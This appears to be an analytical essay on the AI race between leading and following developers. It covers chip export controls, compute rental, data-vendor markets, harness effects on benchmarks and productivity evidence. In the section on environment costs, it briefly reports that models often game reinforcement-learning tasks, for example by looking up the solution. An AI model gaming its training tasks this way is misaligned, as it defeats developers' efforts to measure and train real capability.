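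A small advantage can also be very valuable if only the developer of the best model gets paid, as when a government awards a contract to a single winner. The follower may score almost as well and still earn nothing.

The theory implies that chip restrictions only delay a rival on tasks that require just a certain level of capability, but can keep it behind for as long as they last on tasks where more capability is always useful.

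### The rental market closes

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has not tightened the restrictions every year. In January 2026 the government began considering applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The rule in the Federal Register limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to US customers. Buyers must also prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips.

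Chinese companies also got compute by renting chips in other countries. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that these companies dominate the rental market in South-east Asia.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this market. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule covers data centres outside the United States and counts linked data centres as one. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is a qualifying American company.

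"Significant" means more than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training ran at 40 per cent of that speed, 750 of them would need about five months to do the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that went into R1, and more than four years to do ten times as many. A Chinese developer that stays below the threshold could still run many experiments, but it could not train a new flagship model in a reasonable time.

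The rule still lets Chinese companies lease data centres inside the United States, as The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* points out. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the bureau will judge each request separately, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

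Soon after the announcement, the hourly rent for an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The figures come from the start-up Liquid Compute, as reported in *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg story in The Business Times. Liquid Compute's chief executive said that data centres which had counted on Chinese customers were trying to sell their spare capacity to American ones. But the price had already been falling in October, before the rule, and it was still far above the $4.55 of a year earlier. If the spare chips do go to American developers, the rule will widen the compute gap by giving them more compute as well as leaving Chinese developers with less.

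### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Reuters' sources said Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. The model has roughly 3 trillion weights. One source said better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay, and that the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company claims a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models three or four times that size.

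Moonshot depends more on rented chips. It has released a major model about every six months, and a source told Reuters that the company expects the interval to stretch to 12 months or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, looked for more compute in Europe and made plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

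Longer intervals between models would also raise the average lag, by three months if a developer releases one every 12 months instead of every six. Smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro would reduce the effect.

The catch-up calculation gives a rough estimate of how a lasting loss of chips could affect the lag. If a follower's training compute stopped growing while the leader's kept growing fivefold a year, the lag would increase by about seven months every year, so a lag of 5.5 months would become almost 13 after a year. If the follower kept its chips but could no longer distil, the lag would rise to 10.5 months and then stop growing.

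Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that he expects defences against distillation to slow post-training, and therefore updates to existing models, fairly soon. He expects limits on rented compute to mostly affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

Most of the evidence for these delays comes from a few anonymous sources, and the Moonshot dates are forecasts. The chip rule cannot have caused much of the lag in November, because it had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported that GLM-5.5 was late, and existing rental services could continue for another three months. Earlier restrictions may have contributed, but nobody can observe how many chips Chinese developers would have had without them.

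### Huawei chips, and other reasons for a wider gap

Some Chinese developers are trying to avoid the problem by using domestic chips. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's programming platform to Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware, and Z.ai has also worked with Huawei. Huawei's chips are much slower. Tom's Hardware lists 2 quadrillion operations a second for the forthcoming Ascend 950DT at its lowest precision, and 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. If the figures are comparable, it would take around 20 Ascends to match one Rubin, before allowing for the difficulty of making them work together. The Ascend also has half the memory.

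The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough compute for training. He expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can stay reliable through long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term but thinks domestic chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

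The gap could widen in 2027 even if the chip rule had little effect. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and contain millions of chips, so the compute gap would probably grow without the rule. Epoch AI also expects leading developers to speed up their research by running more and better AI models than their competitors can, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie suggested months before the November rule that the American lead might be growing. GLM-5.5 is also about four times as large as the model behind GLM-5.4, which could itself cause delays.

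Differences between Chinese companies should make the cause of any slowdown easier to identify. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while other developers train on both Nvidia and domestic hardware. If the loss of rented compute is the main problem, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind DeepSeek and Z.ai after February 2027. If all four slow down together, the more likely explanation would be tighter defences against distillation or faster progress by the leaders.

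## Which data are hard for a follower to obtain?

The hardest data for a follower to get are measurements that exist only inside another company's laboratory or factory. Records of people using a leader's product are also private, but followers have come close to the frontier without them. Followers can collect or generate much of their training data and buy a good deal of the rest, sometimes from the leaders' suppliers.

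### Public text, and tasks generated from public code

Any developer can collect the public text and code that give a model its broad knowledge during pre-training. Chinese text makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content, according to Stan (2026) in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, and Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028. But Chinese developers can download English text too, so the shortage of Chinese text probably matters more for questions about subjects such as Chinese law than for mathematics or programming.

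The web has few ready-made tasks for reinforcement learning, but developers can generate programming tasks automatically. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the builders of SWE-rebench, a public collection of such tasks, did this.

1. They started with 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to about 30,000 public projects.
2. They kept the accepted changes that had a clear description and came with new or altered tests.
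3. They had a language model work out how to install each project.
4. They ran the tests, and kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change and every failing test passed after it.

This left 21,336 tasks, under 5 per cent of the original changes. Another project, SWE-smith, adds bugs to working code and keeps those that break at least one test. Data that programs or models produce in this way are called synthetic data. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from the code-hosting site GitHub, so a follower can get tens of thousands of tasks from public sources.

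Private code is harder to come by. Kourabi and Patel believe that some failed start-ups have found buyers mainly because of their code.

### What experts and environments cost

The quality of an answer in law, medicine or finance usually cannot be tested automatically, so developers pay professionals to write tasks, solutions and rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. Reinforcement learning environments let the model practise such work over many steps, for example in a copy of Slack or Excel.

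Barber and Denain collected answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, though a very complex programming task can cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. Finding experts is easier than checking their work. Models often find ways to get a high score without doing the task, such as looking up the solution, and preventing this takes many rounds of corrections.

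Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives this estimate for one task:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts × 5 training runs = $2,400

At that rate, 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each would cost a developer $10 million, plus $24 million for compute. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in making expensive tasks look worthwhile. A developer with its own chips would also probably pay less than $15 per million tokens. Still, a follower that can afford the tasks may not have the chips to make full use of them.

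The newest tasks may also be too hard for a follower's model. In the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1, a model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts get the same score. If it succeeds on a fraction p of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 64 is

1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴

Suppose the leader's model succeeds 3 per cent of the time and the follower's 0.1 per cent. The leader then has an 86 per cent chance of getting at least one success to learn from, compared with 6 per cent for the follower. The follower might do better to buy the same task a few months later, when its model has improved. In *Open models recap*, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect suggests to Lambert that the task might also cost less by then.

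### How much leaders and followers spend

Each leading developer was spending roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation by September 2025, according to *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025). *Feeding the machine* gives a rough industry estimate of over $10 billion for training data in 2025, nearly all of it from about five companies, or almost $2 billion each. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments alone over the following year. ForkLog, a news site, puts OpenAI's planned spending on experts and environments at about $1 billion in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030. These figures are plans and outside estimates that don't all count the same things, but they suggest that a leading developer spends on the order of $1 billion a year on data. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 was far larger, at about $19 billion.

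Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese developers together spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, which averages some $83 million each. The figure is not very reliable. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk traces it to two data entrepreneurs, who relied on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers much more than environments, for which EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* found no separate estimate, and it leaves out purchases from Chinese suppliers.

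If both sets of figures are right, a leader spends about 12 times what a large Chinese developer spends with American vendors. The gap in useful data is probably smaller because leaders often pay for exclusive rights. Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones. At that premium, a leader would pay $330 million to $415 million for exclusive rights to all the material that cost a follower $83 million on shared terms.

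### The same vendors sell to rivals

ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* found at least nine American companies that sell data to Chinese developers. Its evidence includes records of Mercor, one of the largest vendors, selling software engineering environments to Alibaba. Chinese developers have reportedly bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI, because those two companies' purchases show which products are worth having. Some of the trade is in off-the-shelf datasets, which vendors can sell to any number of customers, as Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* explains.

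Some data vendors depend more on Chinese customers than others. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) cites Forbes as reporting that these customers bring AfterQuery at least $50 million a year, which is about half of its revenue according to ChinaTalk. At Mercor, they made up about 2 per cent of second-quarter revenue, or roughly $40 million a year. Mercor's chief executive later put the share below 1 per cent, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (December 2026). The company still plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese customers, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

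Vendors have good reasons to sell widely, since another copy of a finished environment costs almost nothing to supply and the environment loses value as models improve. Anthropic may have made it easier for them to do so. Kourabi and Patel say it is often the first customer of new environment companies and sometimes advises them on construction, and they think it wants many competing suppliers so that prices fall. Suppliers that learned from Anthropic can then use that experience to serve its rivals, even if an exclusive contract stops them from selling the same product.

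Buying proven reinforcement learning environments saves a follower only the attempts its model would have wasted in bad ones, because the model still has to make its own attempts in the good ones. ChinaTalk argues that buying them saves Chinese developers a lot of compute, since the model's attempts at tasks take up more than 70 per cent of reinforcement learning time, but this probably overstates the saving.

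A follower could also get around an exclusive contract by stealing the data. On 30 March 2026, a group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, and someone allegedly offered it for sale for $1 million. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* points out that Mercor pays its contractors more than that every day. But no outsider knows how much of the 4 terabytes was training data, so it may have been worth much less than it sounds.

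The United States does not restrict these sales the way it restricts chip sales. Townhall reports that the advocacy group CASE wants targeted limits, but Chinese developers may soon have domestic suppliers. One such supplier, UniPat, was in talks in September 2026 to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Investors may be more optimistic than sales justify. Osawa's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*, published the same month, describes a company with just $30 million in orders. Huxiu also reports that Chinese developers have blacklisted some suppliers after finding that the suppliers' data was disorganized.

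It is unclear how much the purchases have helped. Kourabi and Patel believe that bought environments played a huge part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, but no one has published a comparison of either model with and without them. In April 2026, Lambert was struck by how little outside data Chinese developers seemed to use. By July he had started to hear that they wanted to buy more. Brand, who was on the same trip as Lambert, doubts that the developers told them everything.

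### Do users make a leader's model better?

A popular product might give its owner a lasting advantage, because more users produce more training data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* describes a loop between product and model in which know-how builds up, using the coding tool Cursor as its example. Sequoia invests in AI companies, so it has a reason to favor this idea.

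A coding tool can record the user's request, the code that the model proposed and what the user did next. The company that runs the tool can then reward a model for code that the user kept and penalize it for code that the user deleted. It can also turn the session into a new task by giving a model the same project and request, and scoring the model's code with the tests that the user's finished code passed.

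Cursor reported in September 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning on live user responses to improve the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful to programmers but isn't evidence that it could solve harder problems.

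Suggested edits are also unusually good training data, because the user responds within seconds. In longer jobs, an accepted change may contain a fault that no one notices for weeks. The developers in Hua's study merged over 90 per cent of proposed changes, and a model can learn little when nearly every session gets the same score.

The strongest evidence against a large advantage from customer data is that Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic. Brand thinks having fewer customers even helps them, since they need fewer chips to serve users. They can also buy some customer data. Huxiu reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a trace of one user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan for a full record of a piece of work. At seven yuan to the dollar, 10,000 traces would cost about $1.4 million to $4.3 million. When the founder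 of a profitable app asked a friend at DeepSeek for advice on technology, the friend told him to sell his data instead.

Having many users does not guarantee a leading model for expert work. Google's office software has hundreds of millions of users, yet its best model came fifth in November 2026 on GDPx, a test of expert work that Kan, Megalaa and colleagues built with 14 specialist data companies (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). It scored 10.9 per cent, against 19.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. However, Google may not have trained on much of its data about its users. In January, Kourabi and Patel thought that company politics was a bigger obstacle to doing so than technology.

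Usage data may still help with rare problems that a developer wouldn't think to write tasks for. Brand liked Kimi K3's simple code but found that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, caught unusual cases that K3 had missed. That advantage might equally come from more compute or better expert data. Records from other companies' products would be less useful for finding rare problems, because they don't show where the follower's own model goes wrong.

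### AlphaFold 3 and the drug companies' private data

Laboratory measurements can teach a model things that nobody has written down, but they are expensive to produce. A biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours or days. At $500 each, 64 attempts would cost $32,000, while Mechanize's figures put 64 attempts at a coding task at $480. Published results are a poor substitute in some fields because papers often disagree on basic measurements. Factory data are also hard to get. To learn which settings cause defects in a chip, a company has to run a production line or get the records from someone who does.

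Protein structure prediction is unusual because biologists have shared their measurements for decades. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held about 170,000 structures. In May 2024 Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. They described the method but withheld the code for six months, and they do not allow commercial use of the weights.

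Public data helped rivals catch up with AlphaFold 3 quickly. Four months after it was published, the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 and reported a success rate of 77 per cent on a test of predicting how drug-like molecules fit into proteins, against 76 per cent for AlphaFold 3. In November 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, with weights and training code that companies could use freely. They said it was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. Both groups relied mainly on publicly available molecular structures. They also had AlphaFold 3's published method, but it would have been of little use without the data.

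Drug companies also have large private collections, including structures of their own compounds bound to proteins. AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and several others have joined a project to train OpenFold3, another open model of the AlphaFold 3 type, on such structures. Each company trains the model on its own computers and shares only the changes to the weights, so none has to show its data to the others.

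There seems to be no public comparison in which an open model matches a system trained on drug companies' private data. That doesn't prove the private systems are better, because a fair test needs structures that neither model has seen, and many of the most relevant ones are in the same private archives. The extra data might also add little for proteins that the public archive already covers well. The open groups have shown that a rival can copy a model of this kind within months when the data are public, but this is little evidence of how long it would take when the data are private.

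### Three questions to ask about any data

How well data protect a leader depends on whether a follower can buy or generate them, and whether a machine can check the model's answers. Automatic checking often matters most, because it lets a follower use reinforcement learning without paying an expert to grade each attempt. Reasoning training has worked best on tasks that a machine can check, as SemiAnalysis observed in June 2025.

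| Data | Can a follower buy them? | Can it generate them? | Can a machine check the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Free to collect | Partly | Rarely |
| Mathematics and coding tasks | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Expert tasks in law or finance | Yes, unless exclusive | Partly | With a good rubric |
| Copies of office software | Yes, unless exclusive | Yes, with enough programmers | Often |
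| Records of a leader's users | Only similar records | Only by attracting users | Sometimes |
| Private laboratory or factory data | Rarely | Only by repeating the measurements | Rarely without an experiment |

Suppose a company announces an AI system that designs better batteries. If the company trained the system on published measurements, and a simulation that needs little compute can check the designs, rivals could plausibly match the system within months. If the company used ten years of its own test results, a rival would have to buy those results or run its own tests, and having more chips wouldn't shorten a battery test that takes a year.

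## Does having an equal model give equal results?

Often it doesn't, and the results can be very different. A model produces text, code or commands, which an organisation still has to turn into something it can use or sell. Fitting a model into an organisation, which engineers call integration, can limit the results more than the model does. An organisation with a slightly worse model may therefore lose little by it, because something else is limiting its results.

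### Two insurers with the same model

Suppose two insurers buy the same model to handle claims for water damage. The first puts it in a harness that keeps track of each claim, gives the model access to policies and repair prices, and lets it pay small claims without approval. Its staff have learned which claims the model tends to get wrong, and they check those. At the second insurer, employees paste letters into a chat window, copy the model's drafts into an old claims system, and send every claim to the same three managers who approved them before.

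The model reads a letter equally well at both companies, but the second will settle few more claims than before because three managers can approve only so many in a day. Neither company's model can detect damp behind a wall, so someone still has to visit the house with a moisture meter.

### ARC-AGI-3: 62.7 or 99.9 per cent

The cleanest measurement of how much difference a harness can make comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and how to win. Humans can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives Astra's best score as 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another.

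A model retains between requests only what the harness sends back to it, and the two harnesses send back different things. ARC Prize's Standard harness returns the notes that the model chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, using OpenAI's own features, and condenses the record when a game runs long. The table shows the score and cost of the test at four settings for how much the model reasons.

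| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's score in the second harness with reasoning effort set to none was 34 points above its best score in the first. The second harness was also cheaper at every setting and used about half as many tokens on games that both harnesses solved.

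Only the harness changed, so it almost certainly caused the difference. The result may not apply to other work, though. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most real problems. On coding tasks, Vats and Golev found differences of only 0 to 8 points between harnesses. One likely reason is that a coding agent's work stays on disk, where the model can reread it, while a model that loses its understanding of a game has to rebuild it.

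A follower can copy a good harness too, perhaps more easily than a model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the two features in July, when the company used them with GPT-5.6 Sol. Strands Agents claims that its open-source harness raised Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16 per cent, to 99.95 per cent. That is a vendor's test of its own product, and I would want to know that it used the same games before comparing the two scores. If the result holds up, a free harness closed what had looked like a large gap between models.

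### Seventeen times as much code, 1.3 times as many releases

Software developers have used AI heavily for longer than people in most other professions, and their work leaves public records at every stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The study matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers in the adopter's own year might have been using AI without leaving a trace.

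The table gives the estimated activity of developers who adopted all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools.

| Stage of the work | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

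Commits rose by 180 per cent (a factor of 2.8), while releases rose by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. Someone has to review the code, decide whether it belongs in the project and prepare the release. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so more code is a very poor substitute for missing reviewers.

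In a simplified version with just two equally important inputs, that elasticity gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code, review and output all start at 1, the formula gives these results.

| Code written | Review capacity | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 |
| unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.42 |

If the follower's model lets a company write twice as much code and the leader's model lets it write four times as much, the leader's customers end up with less than 4 per cent more output than the follower's. But if two companies both use the leader's model, the one with twice the review capacity gets nearly twice the output. Limited review capacity may be why Hua found no measurable effect on merged code when developers lost access to Fable 5.

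Nobody assigned the tools at random, and developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to two tools that don't use AI, and found very small effects. A bigger weakness is that they inferred the bottleneck from the pattern of results and did not measure what happens when a team gets more reviewers. Their data also cover only public projects, which excludes most of the software that companies write for themselves.

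Data from four app marketplaces give little support to the idea that each release now contains more improvements, which would mean that a count of releases could also understate the benefit. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch has not grown in any of the four marketplaces. The share of new apps that hardly anyone uses has risen. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether many of the extra apps are poor or people are slow to find the good ones.

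### Large firms add agents, earnings stay put

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in companies, based on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, 40 per cent said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The survey also found that 80 per cent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37 per cent saw any effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as in 2025.

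The contrast between 40 and 37 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figures describe different groups. The 37 per cent covers organisations of every size, and only 36 per cent of respondents work at large ones. A 13-point rise among large firms is therefore about 5 points of the whole sample, so the earnings figure could not have moved much even if every firm that newly scaled agents had profited. That figure also counts *any* effect on earnings, so it would not change if a firm's small gain became a large one. On a stricter measure, about 6 per cent of respondents credited AI with significant value and at least 5 per cent of earnings, the same as the year before, but a rise among large firms alone would have had a limited effect on this figure too.

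Nearly three-quarters of the firms in that 6 per cent said they had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. They more often had a structure that joins up the company's scattered data, a rule for when a person must check the model's output, and a process for measuring results. They also spent more. There were only 92 of these firms, and good management might explain both the redesign and the higher earnings from AI. Still, many of the other firms could presumably buy the same models, so better models are unlikely to be the main difference.

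Running costs can also be a limit. One respondent in five said their organisation had restricted its use of AI because of them. Agents had made the least progress where the work is physical. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* puts the share scaling agents at 3 per cent in manufacturing and 12 per cent in IT.

### 77 people with the same models in a laboratory

A randomised trial avoids the problem of who chooses to use AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched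 off.

The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent).

The models already did very well on tests of knowledge. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). But in the trial, the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a novice may not notice such errors or know what to ask next. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that a written answer leaves out. Heavier use of the models did not predict success in the one task where Hong and colleagues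 could test this.

AI may still have helped people in the trial. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. On growing cells, the easiest core task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI typically multiplied the success rate by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

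The models are now more than a year old, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them, which would not make anyone an expert. So the trial does not show the most that a skilled person could do with a model from late 2026. It also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which would be further obstacles for a novice outside a trial.

By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and on some tasks better than experts. The two studies used different tasks and people, so comparing them can't show how much the physical work matters, but the difference in results suggests that it does matter, as do the trial's own records.

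### Battleships, stealth fighters and copied software

Governments face these obstacles on a larger scale. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue that weapons have become so much more complex that a rising state can no longer catch up cheaply by copying the leader's. Scholars of international relations had long assumed it could, and Gilli and Gilli agree that this was once true.

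The Gillis compare two attempts to match another country's weapons. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought and became a serious rival at sea. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters, despite modern communications, a global market in components and suspected cyber espionage. In an article for War on the Rocks, the Gillis attribute part of the difficulty to tacit know-how, which spies can't steal.

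The more parts a machine has, the more reliable each one must be. An F-35 has more than 300,000 parts. If each had a one-in-ten-million chance of failing on a flight, about 3 per cent of flights would have a failure somewhere. If the chance were one in a million, the figure would be 26 per cent. Most such failures would be minor, but some parts have no backup. The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) gives the example of a single-engine fighter, for which even a 0.1 per cent chance of turbofan failure is too high.

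Two cases a century apart cannot establish a general law, and they don't cover what China has built since 2018. According to another column in The Diplomat (2019), many weapons are much easier to master than a stealth fighter, so the argument may apply only to the most advanced ones.

Unlike fighter aircraft, AI models can be copied perfectly, because copying a file of weights requires no factory and introduces no manufacturing faults. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz expects software to spread faster than hardware, and technology with commercial uses to spread faster than technology that only armies want. His example is the Reaper, a remotely piloted drone. A version that flew itself could look exactly the same from outside, because the difference would be in the software. A state that copied the software would still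 need the drone, and the Gillis' argument would apply to the drone.

### Why Britain lost its lead in aircraft carriers

Horowitz argues that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on what it costs and how much an armed force must change to use it. He thinks changing the organisation is often the harder part.

Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. Its navy was the world's best at fighting with battleships, so it used the carrier as a base for planes that would spot targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as floating airfields that could attack on their own. This use of carriers was also hard to copy. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, though it may also have needed carriers less. In the mid-19th century, every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time,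 but Prussia was the first to combine them to move an army quickly. The other countries then reorganised and caught up.

In both examples, several states had access to the equipment but got unequal results. The carrier example also shows that being good at the old way of fighting can be a handicap. Horowitz sees the same risk for the United States with AI. A program that sorts drone footage is easy to adopt because it threatens nobody's position, but swarms of cheap drones that replace expensive aircraft would threaten the pilots who run the air force. He blames this kind of resistance for the end of the X-47B, an American drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself.

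Horowitz chose these historical examples to illustrate a theory, and in 2018 he could not cite any armed force that had reorganised itself around AI. But if he is right, a follower with the same model and fewer old habits could get more from it than the leader does.

### Ding's case for spreading a technology widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* explains his view that great powers rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through many industries than by inventing them first.

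Suppose one country's models raise output by 12 per cent at companies that use them well, and those companies make up 20 per cent of its economy. Its total output rises by 2.4 per cent. A rival's weaker models raise output by only 10 per cent at such companies, but those companies make up half its economy, so its total output rises by 5 per cent.

Ding thinks China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is strong at innovation but weak at spreading the results, so its rise is less likely to last than its inventions suggest. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) uses his term but notes that innovation and diffusion often go together, because the country that pioneers a method has a head start in using it and others may lack the tacit knowledge to absorb it.

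The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* takes the opposite view, arguing that China's main advantage is quick deployment at scale. China deploys more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction. Both views could be right. A port is one large project with one owner, while Ding is concerned with use across the whole economy. That includes thousands of ordinary firms with no engineers to spare, and counts of robots and ports don't measure how those firms are doing.

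Fast copying makes integration more important. The Modern War Institute argues that if rivals can reproduce an idea in months, advantage goes to whoever has the compute, the talent and an organisation that can put the idea to use quickly.

### Could agents do the integrating?

Much of integration is software work, and agents are good at software. They might soon connect themselves to a company's databases, build their own tools and check their own output. An equal model would then come much closer to giving equal results.

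There are some signs in 2026 that tools that once came from a supplier, including those that connect a model to a company's systems, may be getting easier to make. When ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness, which let it run its own code, Astra built a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. In the McKinsey survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because it could build the same thing with coding agents.

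The best data on actual output, from Demirer and colleagues, are less encouraging. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10 per cent and agents working alongside a developer by about 20 per cent. Together these account for the whole 30 per cent increase, so agents that work alone seem to have added almost nothing to releases. They do take over a later stage of the work by preparing whole pull requests, but people still had to review those. However, the study covers developers who adopted the tools by December 2025, and today's agents are considerably better.

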